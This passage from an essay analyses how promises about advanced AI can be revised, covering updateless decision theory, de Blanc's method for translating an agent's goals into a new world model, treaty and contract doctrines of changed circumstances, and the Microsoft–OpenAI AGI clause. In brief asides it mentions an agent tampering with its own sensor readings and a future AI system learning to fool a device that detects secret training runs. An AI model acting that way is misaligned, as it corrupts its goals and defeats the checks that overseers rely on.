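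A normal opponent can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If he predicts that she will reconsider and yield, he will dare in order to make her aware of the stubborn type, and she will lose 1. If she were closed-minded, he would swerve and she would lose nothing.

Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the best policy by its revised probabilities and also be immune to this kind of exploitation. They define a rule for each goal. Under ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness, the agent switches to the best policy by its revised probabilities, among those consistent with what it has already done. Under the unexploitable version, it makes the same switch unless that would let an adversary exploit it, in which case it keeps its old policy. Alice dares under the unexploitable rule, and at a *p* of 1/2 she loses 5 on average, whereas she would lose 1 by yielding. Macé and colleagues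 prefer the first rule and think the second gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation.

In this game they seem to be right. If Alice had known about stubborn opponents all along, she would have chosen to yield, and normal opponents would have exploited that too. But the rule also rewards people for acting stubborn. If rivals can change what Alice thinks she should have believed, they will compete to do so, which restarts the commitment race in another form.

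For promises, the first rule suggests asking what the parties would have agreed to if they had thought of this case. A state that regrets a deal to share resources because it has pulled ahead is not released, because the deal was meant to cover that situation. But if the drafters of the promise to displaced workers had thought of rents, they would probably have added an exception, so the company has a good case for changing how it helps.

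### What should the promiser have believed?

The rule depends on a probability that nobody held at the time, and there may be no fact about what it should have been. Macé and colleagues leave this open. They mention the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal weight and puts Alice's *p* at 1/2, though they call the example unrealistic. The result also depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she counts nineteen kinds of normal opponent and one stubborn kind, *p* falls to 1/20 and she drives on.

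Another proposal, reverse Bayesianism, requires that adding a new possibility leave the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones unchanged. Suppose officials think there is a 75% chance that a rival has stopped training large AI models and a 25% chance that it is training them in secret. They then think of a third possibility, that an ally is training models on the rival's behalf, and give it 20%. The old probabilities fall to 60% and 20%, so their ratio is still three to one. The rule doesn't determine what probability the new possibility should get, so Alice can't use it to work out whether *p* is above 1/10.

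Even the part about ratios is doubtful. Macé and colleagues cite objections by Mahtani and by Steele and Stefánsson, who argue that learning of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Suppose the officials had relied on satellite pictures that showed no large data centre running, and someone then points out that a developer can spread training across many small sites. Secret training should now seem more likely relative to a halt, so three to one is no longer a sensible ratio.

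Demski accepts that the starting probabilities are uncertain and treats this as a reason for open-mindedness. Omega might return every week and ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. A strictly updateless agent would pay forever, for the benefit of a world where the coin landed heads, though that world never came about. An agent might also start out thinking it has a 50% chance of ending up in a world run by lizards, who richly reward anyone whose policy isn't updateless. It would then turn down good bargains on Earth for the sake of those rewards, even after learning that the lizards don't exist. Any agent open-minded enough to learn about the world will start out giving some weight to absurd possibilities like this.

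Demski uses an example to answer the objection that an agent should trust its starting probabilities because they are its best description of the world. An AI's designers have narrowed human beliefs down to two candidates and can't tell which is right. They would want the AI to find out and change course, especially if acting on the wrong candidate, or on an even mixture of the two, would be catastrophic. People are in the same position with respect to their own beliefs. This is a strong argument for allowing revision, but it doesn't supply a rule for when to revise. A critic could also object that an agent that revises its starting probabilities has an incentive to make itself strictly updateless. Demski replies that nobody has proved that strictly updateless agents would stay that way, and that one with very broad starting probabilities would probably change itself too. *Understanding Trust*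 (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results on when agents keep their decision rules over time.

Demski also suggests, very tentatively, that an agent could treat the two outcomes of the coin as parties to a bargain. Suppose it has $500 and Omega will ask for payment five times. If it maximises the product of its wealth in the two outcomes, it pays twice and then stops, ending with $300 on tails and $20,500 on heads. On this approach, the winner of a race would owe the loser a limited amount because the race could have gone the other way.

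### Who controls what the promiser learns

If a promiser is open-minded, whoever controls what it learns can try to argue it out of its promise, and drafters can't avoid this risk. Alice's opponent does this without lying. Stubborn drivers may well exist, and she would have wanted to know about them, but he chooses which possibility to raise, and when, to suit himself.

A promiser can do the same thing to itself. A company that regrets a promise could ask its AI systems for considerations against keeping it that the drafters overlooked, and receive hundreds within hours, without looking for any on the other side. Many might be true, and an examiner who saw only those would have good reason to grant release.

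The promisee should be able to search too, with the same data, comparable AI systems and enough time to use them before the examiner rules. This would help more than ignoring evidence from interested parties, which wouldn't solve the problem. Alice learns about both the stubborn opponent and the normal one from their dares, so if she refused to learn from dares, she would be closed-minded again.

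## Promises whose key terms may change their meaning

The parties have to agree on what a promise requires before an examiner can decide whether it was mistaken, and new knowledge can also make that unclear. The words in a promise identify what its makers care about only because certain things usually occur together. "Profit" is a good guide to how much a company has gained as long as companies sell things for money and keep the proceeds. Similarly, "person" works as a guide to who should get a share of something as long as human beings are the only candidates.

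Advanced AI could change who counts as a person under a promise. Suppose a group of states promises to divide a $1 trillion fund equally among all persons. With 8 billion people, each gets $125. If courts later count AI systems as persons and companies are running 80 billion copies of them, each person gets about $11, and most of the money goes to those companies.

The word "control" could turn out to cover too little. A state that promises never to take control of a rival's territory probably has soldiers and governors in mind. If its AI systems could persuade the rival's ministers and voters to do whatever it liked, it could keep the promise to the letter and still have the power the rival feared, without sending anyone across the border.

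### Three ways to draft for a change of concepts

"Ontology-conditioned commitment" is a descriptive label for a promise whose terms address possible changes in the meaning of its key words. Lawyers don't use the phrase, but they know the techniques. A company might promise a tenth of its profits to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

The company could fix the meaning at signing by defining profit as net income under the accounting rules in force that day. Many loan agreements that limit a borrower's debt also fix the accounting rules at signing, so a borrower doesn't break the limit just because accountants start counting leases as debt. A frozen definition leaves the company little to argue about, but it only protects against changes in the rules. If the gains from AI reach the company as computing power that it keeps for its own use, net income may be close to zero, and the workers will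 get a tenth of that. The company will also know from the definition exactly which kinds of gain it would have to share, and can avoid them.

Alternatively, the promise could state its purpose and a rule for translating old terms into new ones. It might say the aim is to give displaced workers a tenth of what the company gains from AI, and that if net income stops measuring those gains, the parties must use the closest available measure. This would cover the hoarded computing power. The rule fails when several measures are equally close, or when the purpose has parts that used to coincide but no longer do. The company will then favour the cheapest reading, and may be able to defend it honestly.

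The drafters could also suspend the duty when a named concept fails and pass the question to a stated decider, such as an arbitrator or a panel, so that they don't have to guess now about a world nobody understands yet. However, someone has to decide whether the concept has failed, and a company that can stop paying as soon as it raises the question will raise it early and argue about it for years. The decider may also have disappeared by then, or depend on the company for information. As a partial remedy, the company could pay the average of its last three years' contributions during the dispute into an account that neither side can touch until the decider rules.

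A careful promise might use all three, with a frozen definition for ordinary years, a purpose clause for when the definition gives absurd results, and a decider for when the purpose clause gives no clear answer.

### Translating a goal into a new model of the world

A purpose clause assumes that some translation is best and that people can find it. De Blanc (2011) tried to calculate the best translation for artificial agents in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent models the world as a set of possible states, and its goal gives each state a utility, a number for how good it is. If the agent adopts a better model, that model may not contain the old states. For example, an agent told to keep a room at a certain temperature might define temperature by the movement of atoms, then learn quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects.

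Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which don't depend on any theory. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the readings only stand in for what the programmers care about, and the agent may tamper with them. A promise to pay "whatever the annual report shows as profit" has the same weakness.

De Blanc's method instead compares how the two models behave. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. A table *T* for each action gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a table *A* gives the probability of each observation in each state. Both models have the same actions and observations. The method searches for a map φ that assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. A new state's utility is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by those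 probabilities.

To find φ, the method also builds a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. If the maps are good, the agent should be able to take a new state, translate it into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back, ending up close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should predict similar observations. Writing the old model as 0 and the new one as 1, the best pair of maps makes this total as small as possible:

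Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here *x* runs over the actions, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when they match.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks its corridor has four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five squares. The table gives the best map de Blanc's program found, with rounded figures. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing on the third of the old squares.

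| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over unchanged because both models have a right end that looks different from everywhere else. A goal about the middle of the corridor carries over only approximately, and the agent gets half credit for standing on a square that didn't exist in its old model.

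The search can miss the best map. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step, and different starts led to several different final maps, each better than any map close to it. The table shows the best map from ten runs.

Even a perfect search for the best map between an agent's old and new models can end in a tie. For example, an agent's old model might contain two rooms that look identical, where every action sends it to one or the other at random, and its goal might be to be in room A. Its new model also has two such rooms. Because de Blanc deliberately ignores labels and compares only structure, matching A to either new room fits equally well, even though the two maps give the agent opposite goals.

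Promises can run into the same kind of tie. Suppose hardly anyone has a job to lose by the time the company's payments fall due. "Workers who lose their jobs to AI" might then mean everyone who once had a job, or everyone who would have had one without AI, including people too young to have ever worked. Both groups lack wages because of AI. Former workers have the better claim if the aim was to replace lost income, and the wider group does if the aim was to give people something to live on. De Blanc's maps carry over the utilities but not the reasons behind them, and choosing between these groups depends on those reasons. A purpose clause should therefore say why the promiser chose the recipients.

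De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also needs actions and observations that stay the same when the model changes. Drafters can imitate this stability by tying a promise to things people will probably still be able to measure, such as electricity used or money transferred, as long as they remember that these are stand-ins too.

### Words that outlive their first use

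Judges do this kind of translation without mathematics. In 1858 Costa Rica and Nicaragua signed a treaty that gave Nicaragua the San Juan river and Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". Costa Rican boats later began carrying tourists. Nicaragua argued that *comercio* in 1858 meant trade in goods, so the phrase covered only boats carrying goods for trade. In *Dispute regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the International Court of Justice held that the phrase meant "for the purposes of commerce", and that commerce includes carrying paying passengers, such as tourists.

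The Court based this on what the two states intended in 1858. It reasoned that parties who use a generic word in a treaty of very long or unlimited duration know its meaning is likely to change, so a court should generally presume they wanted the treaty to follow the change. The Court still rejected Costa Rica's claim to a right to send police boats along the river, because policing isn't commerce. Judge Skotnikov agreed about the tourists, but only because Nicaragua had accepted that reading by letting tourist boats through for years. His approach gives interpreters less freedom, but it needs years of settled practice, which a fast transition to advanced AI may not allow.

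In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a deeper reason for reading some words this way. A father who tells his children to treat other people fairly has some examples in mind, but he doesn't mean only those. If the children convinced him that he was wrong about one of them, he would say that his instruction had called for the right treatment all along. In Dworkin's terms, he has given them the concept of fairness, not his conception of it, which is his own view of what fairness requires. A state that promises to share resources "fairly" has likewise promised a concept. If it instead promises equal shares per head, it has promised a conception, and later arguments that some people need more won't change what it owes.

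Sometimes a concept turns out to cover several things that can occur separately, and the law has to specify which one counts. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a person's heart, lungs and brain all stopped within minutes of each other, so the law didn't need to specify which one determined death. Ventilators then allowed a heart to keep beating after the brain had stopped working. In *Smith v. Smith* (1958), an Arkansas court had to decide whether a husband and wife had died at the same time after a car crash. He had died at once, and she had died 17 days later without regaining consciousness. The court ruled that she had outlived him, because someone who is still breathing isn't dead.

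Ten years later a Harvard Medical School committee proposed treating the permanent loss of brain function as death. The Uniform Determination of Death Act (1981), a model law that most American states adopted in some form, counts either the irreversible end of circulation and breathing or the irreversible end of all brain function as death. This changed what "death" meant in murder trials, wills and insurance policies, and no one had to rewrite the wills or policies.

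Practical concerns as well as science shaped the choice of a brain standard for death. The Harvard committee said that the old criteria burdened families and hospitals and caused controversy over organs for transplant. New Jersey exempts people whose religion rejects the brain standard, so Jahi McMath, a girl California doctors declared dead in 2013, was legally alive in New Jersey until 2018. A promise due on her death would have come due in 2013 under California's definition and in 2018 under New Jersey's.

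Originalists object to interpretation that changes with the times, because they hold that a legal text keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted. Antonin Scalia, a justice of the US Supreme Court, argued in *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997) that the constitutional ban on cruel punishments forbids what people considered cruel at the time, and that judges who update it substitute their own values for the voters' decision. In the same way, Nicaragua could say that it never agreed to tour boats. The objection is especially serious for promises about conduct after AGI, because the stronger party may control the court that interprets them, or may have built the AI system that does.

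Dworkin, replying in the same book, distinguishes what drafters meant to say from what they expected to follow from it. Nobody in 1791 expected the right to free speech to cover television, but applying it to television doesn't change its meaning. If the parties chose a broad word when they could have chosen a narrow one, an interpreter who narrows it later also changes the bargain. This argument is persuasive about the river, since paid boat trips are plainly a form of commerce. It is less persuasive about a "fair share", where the interpretation depends mostly on the interpreter's own values. Drafters can avoid much of the dispute by saying which terms are frozen and which may evolve. The company could freeze "a tenth", let "profit" evolve, and leave the interpretation to someone neither side controls.

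### The Microsoft–OpenAI AGI clause

The main real-world test of a promise that depends on a contested AI concept is Microsoft's commercial agreement with OpenAI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI (2019) announced that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI later published fuller terms on a page about its structure, quoted in Fortune (2024). The board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover AGI.

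The clause's purpose is known only from press reports. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* cites New York Times reporting that the clause was meant to prevent Microsoft from misusing AGI. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that it was probably an easy concession in 2019, when AGI seemed remote.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The 2019 announcement instead described a system that can master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. A brilliant AI adviser that could do nothing without supervision might meet the 2019 description but not the Charter's definition. A large fleet of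 competent but unremarkable robots might meet only the Charter's.

The contract stayed secret until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement uses the Charter's definition almost word for word. Reuters points out that the definition leaves much open, including how anyone could measure whether a system meets it before companies had put the system to work across the economy. What counts as economically valuable work also changes, because a task stops being economically valuable when AI makes it very cheap. AI could therefore keep taking over work without ever doing "most" of the valuable work that remains.

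### From a concept to a date

According to a December 2024 report in The Information, in an account Willison reproduces, a 2023 agreement stated that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The report relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors, and the companies had not disclosed the agreement. The Decoder's summary of the report, *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, describes the profit requirement as an addition to the test of capability, while heise online's summary treats it as the whole test. OpenAI then expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 and to make no annual profit until 2029.

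A profit threshold is easier to check than superiority at most valuable work, although judging what a system "could generate" still requires a forecast. The two tests also serve different purposes. A $100 billion trigger is sensible if the point was to make sure that investors got their money before their rights ended, but not if it was to keep a dangerous technology out of one company's hands. A system could be extremely dangerous and earn very little, or earn $100 billion from advertising without being dangerous.

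Meanwhile, the concept of AGI was coming to matter less to the people who had to apply it. In March 2025, The Decoder reports, OpenAI wrote that it no longer saw AGI as a single moment and now viewed the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella had dismissed claims to have reached AGI as "benchmark hacking" and, according to Reuters, preferred to look for 10% growth in the world economy. In late 2025 Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that it hadn't changed the world much.

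Under new terms that OpenAI (2025) published in October, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by the company, a method that lawyers call expert determination. The terms also set fixed end dates for several of Microsoft's rights. In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again, and OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

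| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Pre-AGI technology only | Through 2032, including post-AGI models | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Pre-AGI technology only | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
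| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Pre-AGI technology only | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

Everything in the table comes from the companies' own statements. Willison reads the April wording as ending the AGI clause, as does Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. They are clearly right about the payments, but the announcement doesn't mention the panel or the research rights, so outsiders can't tell whether a finding of AGI would still end those rights early.

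### Drafting and bargaining power

Over seven years the parties replaced a conceptual definition with a numerical threshold, then a panel, then fixed dates. Each change made the trigger easier to apply but less connected to how powerful the technology was. The dates in the 2025 terms were an improvement in one respect, because they guaranteed that the research rights would end even if the panel never agreed on what AGI was. The panel helped less. OpenAI did not give the panel's members or criteria in its October announcement, and being independent doesn't enable experts to apply a vague definition consistently. AI companies' safety policies have the same problem, because their capability thresholds are loosely worded.

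Other industries have learned to avoid vague triggers. Reuters gives the example of catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster strikes. After a five-year dispute over a 2008 hurricane, issuers moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. These triggers work because people have long records of how wind relates to damage. Nobody has such records for AGI, so an equally precise trigger, such as a test score or an amount of computing power, could easily fail to measure what the parties care about.

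The original clause also let OpenAI decide whether AGI had been reached, though OpenAI stood to gain from saying it had. According to Fortune (2025), people saw this sole right to declare AGI as a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. Windows Central notes that Microsoft could have sued for bad faith, but a court would then have had to decide what AGI was. Reuters put OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at about 20% of its revenue, so under the 2025 terms a finding of AGI would have saved OpenAI about $2 billion on every $10 billion of revenue.

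As far as is publicly known, OpenAI never formally declared AGI, so the clause produced no ruling on the definition. It mattered as a bargaining chip. In October 2025 OpenAI wanted to become a for-profit public benefit corporation. Microsoft supported the plan, and the same announcement gave it a stake of roughly 27% and access to post-AGI models, which the clause had originally denied it. In April 2026 OpenAI won the freedom to sell through any cloud provider, and Microsoft gave up exclusivity. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that, in exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from reselling OpenAI's products. Both companies had bargaining power. Foley notes that OpenAI already had deals with Google and Amazon, and that Microsoft hinted at disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

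It is hard to say whether this exit was justified. Once OpenAI came to see progress as gradual, it had a respectable reason to give up a single AGI threshold. But a company acting on that reason could have replaced the threshold with a series of capability levels and tightened Microsoft's access at each one. The April announcement instead cites simplicity, predictability and flexibility, and Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) likewise says both companies wanted clearer financial terms and room to make other deals. These are ordinary commercial motives, and two companies may revise a contract between them whenever both agree.

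If the New York Times was right about the clause's purpose, though, the clause also protected people who weren't parties to the contract. The public had no say when Microsoft gained rights to post-AGI models "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the announcement doesn't describe. Better definitions wouldn't have prevented that, because the only two parties who could enforce the clause could also agree to give it up.

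## How contract and treaty law excuse parties when circumstances change

Microsoft and OpenAI could rewrite their contract because both of them agreed to. When only one side wants release, and the promise doesn't mention what has happened, a court has to apply the general rules of contract law. By default, people who break a contract owe damages even if they weren't at fault and even if keeping it has become much more expensive than they expected. O'Keefe takes the main exceptions from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American case law. These exceptions apply only if the contract doesn't already place the risk on the party who wants to be excused.

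### Impracticability

A court may excuse a party when an event makes performance impracticable, meaning impossible or extremely and unreasonably difficult. Both sides must have made the contract on the basic assumption that the event wouldn't happen, and the party must have made reasonable efforts to overcome the obstacle. Courts have traditionally excused parties when someone whose work the contract requires dies, when something needed for performance is destroyed, or when a new law forbids performance.

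A builder doesn't have to finish repairing a grain elevator that has burned down, and a shipowner doesn't have to sail to a port where rebels are threatening to sink every arriving vessel. But a shipowner who agreed to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for a flat price must still deliver it if the closure of the Suez Canal lengthens the voyage from 10,000 to 13,000 miles.

This exception would rarely help an AI company that regrets promising a tenth of its profits to workers who lose their jobs to AI, since a share of profits never costs more than the company can pay. It might well excuse a company that had promised a copy of its best AI system to an ally of its home country, if its own government then banned the export.

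### The missing procession and the dark neon signs

Sometimes both sides can still do what they promised, but doing so has become pointless for one of them. Lawyers call this frustration of purpose. It excuses that party only if both parties understood the lost purpose as the basis of the deal and the loss goes beyond the ordinary risks of doing business.

The doctrine goes back to *Krell v. Henry* (1903), a decision of the English Court of Appeal. In June 1902, C. S. Henry saw a notice in the windows of Paul Krell's Pall Mall flat offering a view of Edward VII's coronation processions. He agreed to pay £75 to use the rooms during the day on 26 and 27 June, and paid £25 at once, with the other £50 due on 24 June. That morning, news came that the King was seriously ill and the processions would not take place. Henry refused to pay the £50, and Krell sued.

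The contract letters didn't mention the coronation. Krell's lawyers argued that the rooms were still available and that Henry had bought only a chance of seeing a procession, accepting the risk that there wouldn't be one. The judges considered what both men knew as well as what the letters said. They asked whether the procession was the foundation of the contract, whether its cancellation prevented performance, and whether the parties could reasonably have had a cancellation in mind. They decided all three points in Henry's favour, so he didn't have to pay the £50. He had dropped his claim for the deposit, so Krell kept the £25.

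The leading judgment contrasts this with hiring a cab to Epsom on Derby Day at a high price. If the race is called off, the passenger must still pay, because any cab would have done and the race was only the passenger's reason for hiring one. The moral distinction between the point of a promise and the promiser's private motive is similar. The line is hard to draw, though. Lord Justice Romer agreed with the result "with some doubt", because he thought Henry might have accepted the risk of cancellation.

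A California court went further in *20th Century Lites, Inc. v. Goodman* (1944). In September 1941 Herman Goodman took a three-year lease on neon signs for his drive-in restaurant. In August 1942 the US government banned outdoor lighting in the area from sunset to sunrise as a war measure. Goodman offered to give the signs back, and when the company refused, he stopped paying.

The company argued that the lease had only become less profitable, since people could still see the signs by day and Goodman could even light them then. The court replied that Goodman had leased an "electrical advertising display". He had also told the company's agent that he needed lighting at night because his restaurant was partly hidden on a side street. The signs' main purpose was gone, and the minor uses that remained weren't enough to keep the lease in force.

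The government lifted the ban after about fourteen months, but the court held that the lease had ended for good when the ban began. The ruling made sense for a restaurant owner who couldn't know how long the war would last, but under the same rule a temporary disruption could permanently end a promise to share the gains from AI.

### Changes that people saw coming

Five months later, the Supreme Court of California was stricter in *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944). William Murphy had leased a site in Beverly Hills to sell new cars, and in January 1942 the government restricted new-car sales. The landlords let him use the site for any legitimate business and offered to lower the rent, but he left anyway. The court held that he still owed rent. The site was still valuable, and the landlords soon found other tenants.

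The court also held that Murphy should have foreseen the restrictions. When he signed, the car industry was already converting to military production, and the public was rushing to buy cars before they became scarce. The court reasoned that parties should provide for a foreseeable risk, and that if they don't, it is fair to infer that the promiser accepted it. Murphy signed his lease only a month before Goodman signed his, yet the court in the neon case did not discuss whether Goodman should have foreseen wartime lighting limits. The two results are easier to reconcile if they depended on how much value each man had lost.

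Courts still disagree about how broadly the exception applies. The Daily Journal's *World War 2 era case cited in frustration of purpose doctrine* reports that a judge in a COVID-19 dispute found the neon case the closest precedent. Seyfarth Shaw (2020), a law firm that represented an office landlord in New York, reports that a court there rejected a tenant's claim that the pandemic excused it from paying rent.

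*Lloyd v. Murphy* makes it harder to escape a promise about conduct after AGI, because the promiser can't claim that AGI was a surprise when the promise is about AGI. Courts would be right to refuse release to a promiser that has merely pulled ahead, but they might also refuse when AGI brings something the drafters had never imagined. Much depends on how broadly a judge describes the event. "AI changes the economy" was foreseeable, while "companies stop having profits in any recognisable sense" may not have been. O'Keefe notes that the Restatement treats foreseeability as relevant but not decisive, so an American court has some discretion.

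O'Keefe also describes Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield's economic theory that the loss should fall on whichever side could more cheaply have prevented the event or insured against it. An AI company usually knows more than displaced workers about what is coming, and has some control over it. Under this theory, the company should bear most of the risk, although no insurer could cover a change that affected the whole economy at once.

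### Mistakes and unfair bargains

The law of mistake covers errors that already exist when the parties sign. Under the test in LibreTexts' *Mistake*, an error that both sides share releases a party only if it concerns a basic assumption of the contract, materially affects the exchange, and is not a risk that party bears. Wrong predictions don't count as mistakes, and according to Open Casebook, courts have dealt with them under the doctrines of impossibility and frustration.

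Suppose two AI companies agree to limit their training runs, relying on a device that is supposed to detect secret runs. If the device never worked, they were mistaken when they agreed. If it worked until a later AI system learned to fool it, circumstances have changed.

Even a mistake may not release the parties. Under the American Law Institute's rule, people bear the risk of a mistake if they knew when they signed that their knowledge was limited but treated it as sufficient. That describes almost everyone who makes a careful promise about AGI. A drafter who writes "we understand very little about the world after AGI" into the preamble, perhaps to invite a flexible reading, may help defeat a later claim of mistake.

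Courts can also refuse to enforce a bargain that is unconscionable (grossly unfair). But under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-302*, a typical American statute on sales of goods, the bargain must have been unconscionable "at the time it was made". Under the same approach, a court might help someone who sold their claim on future resources for a few dollars if the buyer had exploited their ignorance, but not merely because AI later made the claim worth a fortune.

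### Article 62 and the Danube dams

Treaties have a similar exception in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). A state may leave or suspend a treaty because circumstances have changed only if all of the following are true:

- the change is fundamental, and the parties didn't foresee it
- the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent
- the change radically transforms the duties that remain.

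A state can't use the article to escape a treaty that fixes a boundary, or to escape any treaty if the state caused the change by breaching a duty to the other parties. O'Keefe quotes a 2004 review that found no state had ever won a court case by arguing that circumstances had changed.

Hungary argued in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997) that changed circumstances entitled it to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary had stopped work in 1989, citing dangers to the environment and to Budapest's water supply, and in May 1992 it announced that the treaty would end in six days. That October, Czechoslovakia diverted the river into a canal on its own side.

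Hungary argued that four changes together released it from the 1977 treaty: political upheaval in the region, the project's declining profitability, progress in environmental knowledge, and new environmental law. The Court rejected all of them. The politics and economic system of 1977 weren't tied closely enough to a project for power, flood control and navigation. The project might have become less profitable, but not enough to transform Hungary's obligations. The advances in environmental knowledge and law were not "completely unforeseen".

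The Court also reasoned that Hungary had less reason to leave the treaty because the treaty could adapt, a feature that matters to anyone drafting a promise meant to last. Three articles required the parties to protect water quality, nature and fishing, and the two states could use them to bring new knowledge into their joint plans. But this required both states to agree, and they hadn't. Czechoslovakia wouldn't suspend the works, and Hungary wouldn't study the environmental effects until it did. The Court found both states in breach and told them to negotiate. In its announcement of the ruling, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the Court said they should "look afresh" at the power plant's effects on the environment.

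A more recent dispute was about how broadly to describe what a state foresaw. In July 2025 Ukraine suspended its duties under the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines. Its foreign ministry had said that Russia's invasion and mass use of mines "could not have been foreseen" when Ukraine joined (quoted in Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*, 2025). A draft law added that Ukraine had relied on a 1994 memorandum in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

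In *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reply that Ukraine could have foreseen some war, even if not this one, and that the treaty applies "under any circumstances". They also argue that Article 62 doesn't cover the outbreak of hostilities. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that in December 2025 the treaty's members concluded that it does not allow suspension. Their position is easy to defend for a treaty about weapons of war. But a treaty about AI that applied "under any circumstances" would be equally hard to suspend, even in circumstances its drafters could not have imagined.

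### Terms that leave something open

Because the general rules are narrow, parties who want more flexibility have to write it into their agreement. O'Keefe describes four kinds of terms that do this.

| Term | What it leaves open | Who fills it in | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option | Whether a deal on fixed terms goes ahead | The holder of the option | Any time before it expires |
| Force majeure clause | Which outside events excuse performance | The affected party, subject to challenge in court | When such an event occurs |
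| Flexible standard, such as "best efforts" | How much the promiser must do | The promiser, then a court if there is a dispute | When the duty falls due |
| Duty to renegotiate | The new terms | Both parties together | After an agreed trigger |

In an option contract, one side pays to keep an offer open. O'Keefe's example is a buyer who pays $100 for the right to buy a piece of land for $5,000 within thirty days. The holder can learn more before deciding, but can't change the terms. For promises about AGI, who holds the option matters a great deal. If an AI company could choose between paying displaced workers a tenth of its profits and giving them a tenth of its computing power, it would pick whichever turned out to be worth less. If the workers' council held the option, it could choose computing power when profits no longer reflected what the company had gained, so the promise would adapt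 without releasing the company from its obligation.

A force majeure clause lists events such as fires, strikes and government orders, usually with a general phrase for anything else beyond a party's control. It typically suspends the duty only while the obstacle lasts, which avoids the all-or-nothing result in the neon case. The party must give notice and show that it couldn't have overcome the obstacle, and it must not have caused the event itself. An AI company therefore couldn't rely on upheaval caused by its own systems, though it might be able to if a competitor's systems were responsible. The rule against causing the event prevents a developer from creating its own excuse, but it also rules out release in some cases where the developer has a good reason.

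A court can enforce a flexible standard when it has something to measure conduct against. O'Keefe contrasts two publishing cases. In one, a court enforced a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence", because the book trade has known standards. In the other, a publisher and an author had promised to use their "best efforts" to agree on renewing a contract, and the court found this too vague to enforce. A promise to use best efforts to share the benefits of AGI looks more like the second, because nobody has done it before and so there is no normal practice to compare it with. The drafters could write a standard into the promise, for example by requiring the company to spend at least as large a share of its gains each year as it did on average in the three years before AGI.

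A duty to renegotiate settles the least in advance. A 1994 model contract for oil and gas exploration in Qatar requires talks if new laws affect the contractor's finances, with the aim of restoring the contract's "economic equilibrium". Such a duty usually requires each side to share relevant information, give reasons for its proposals and avoid acting to pre-empt the outcome during the talks. It doesn't usually require them to agree. If talks fail, the contract may lapse, though more often it sends the dispute to a third party for a decision.

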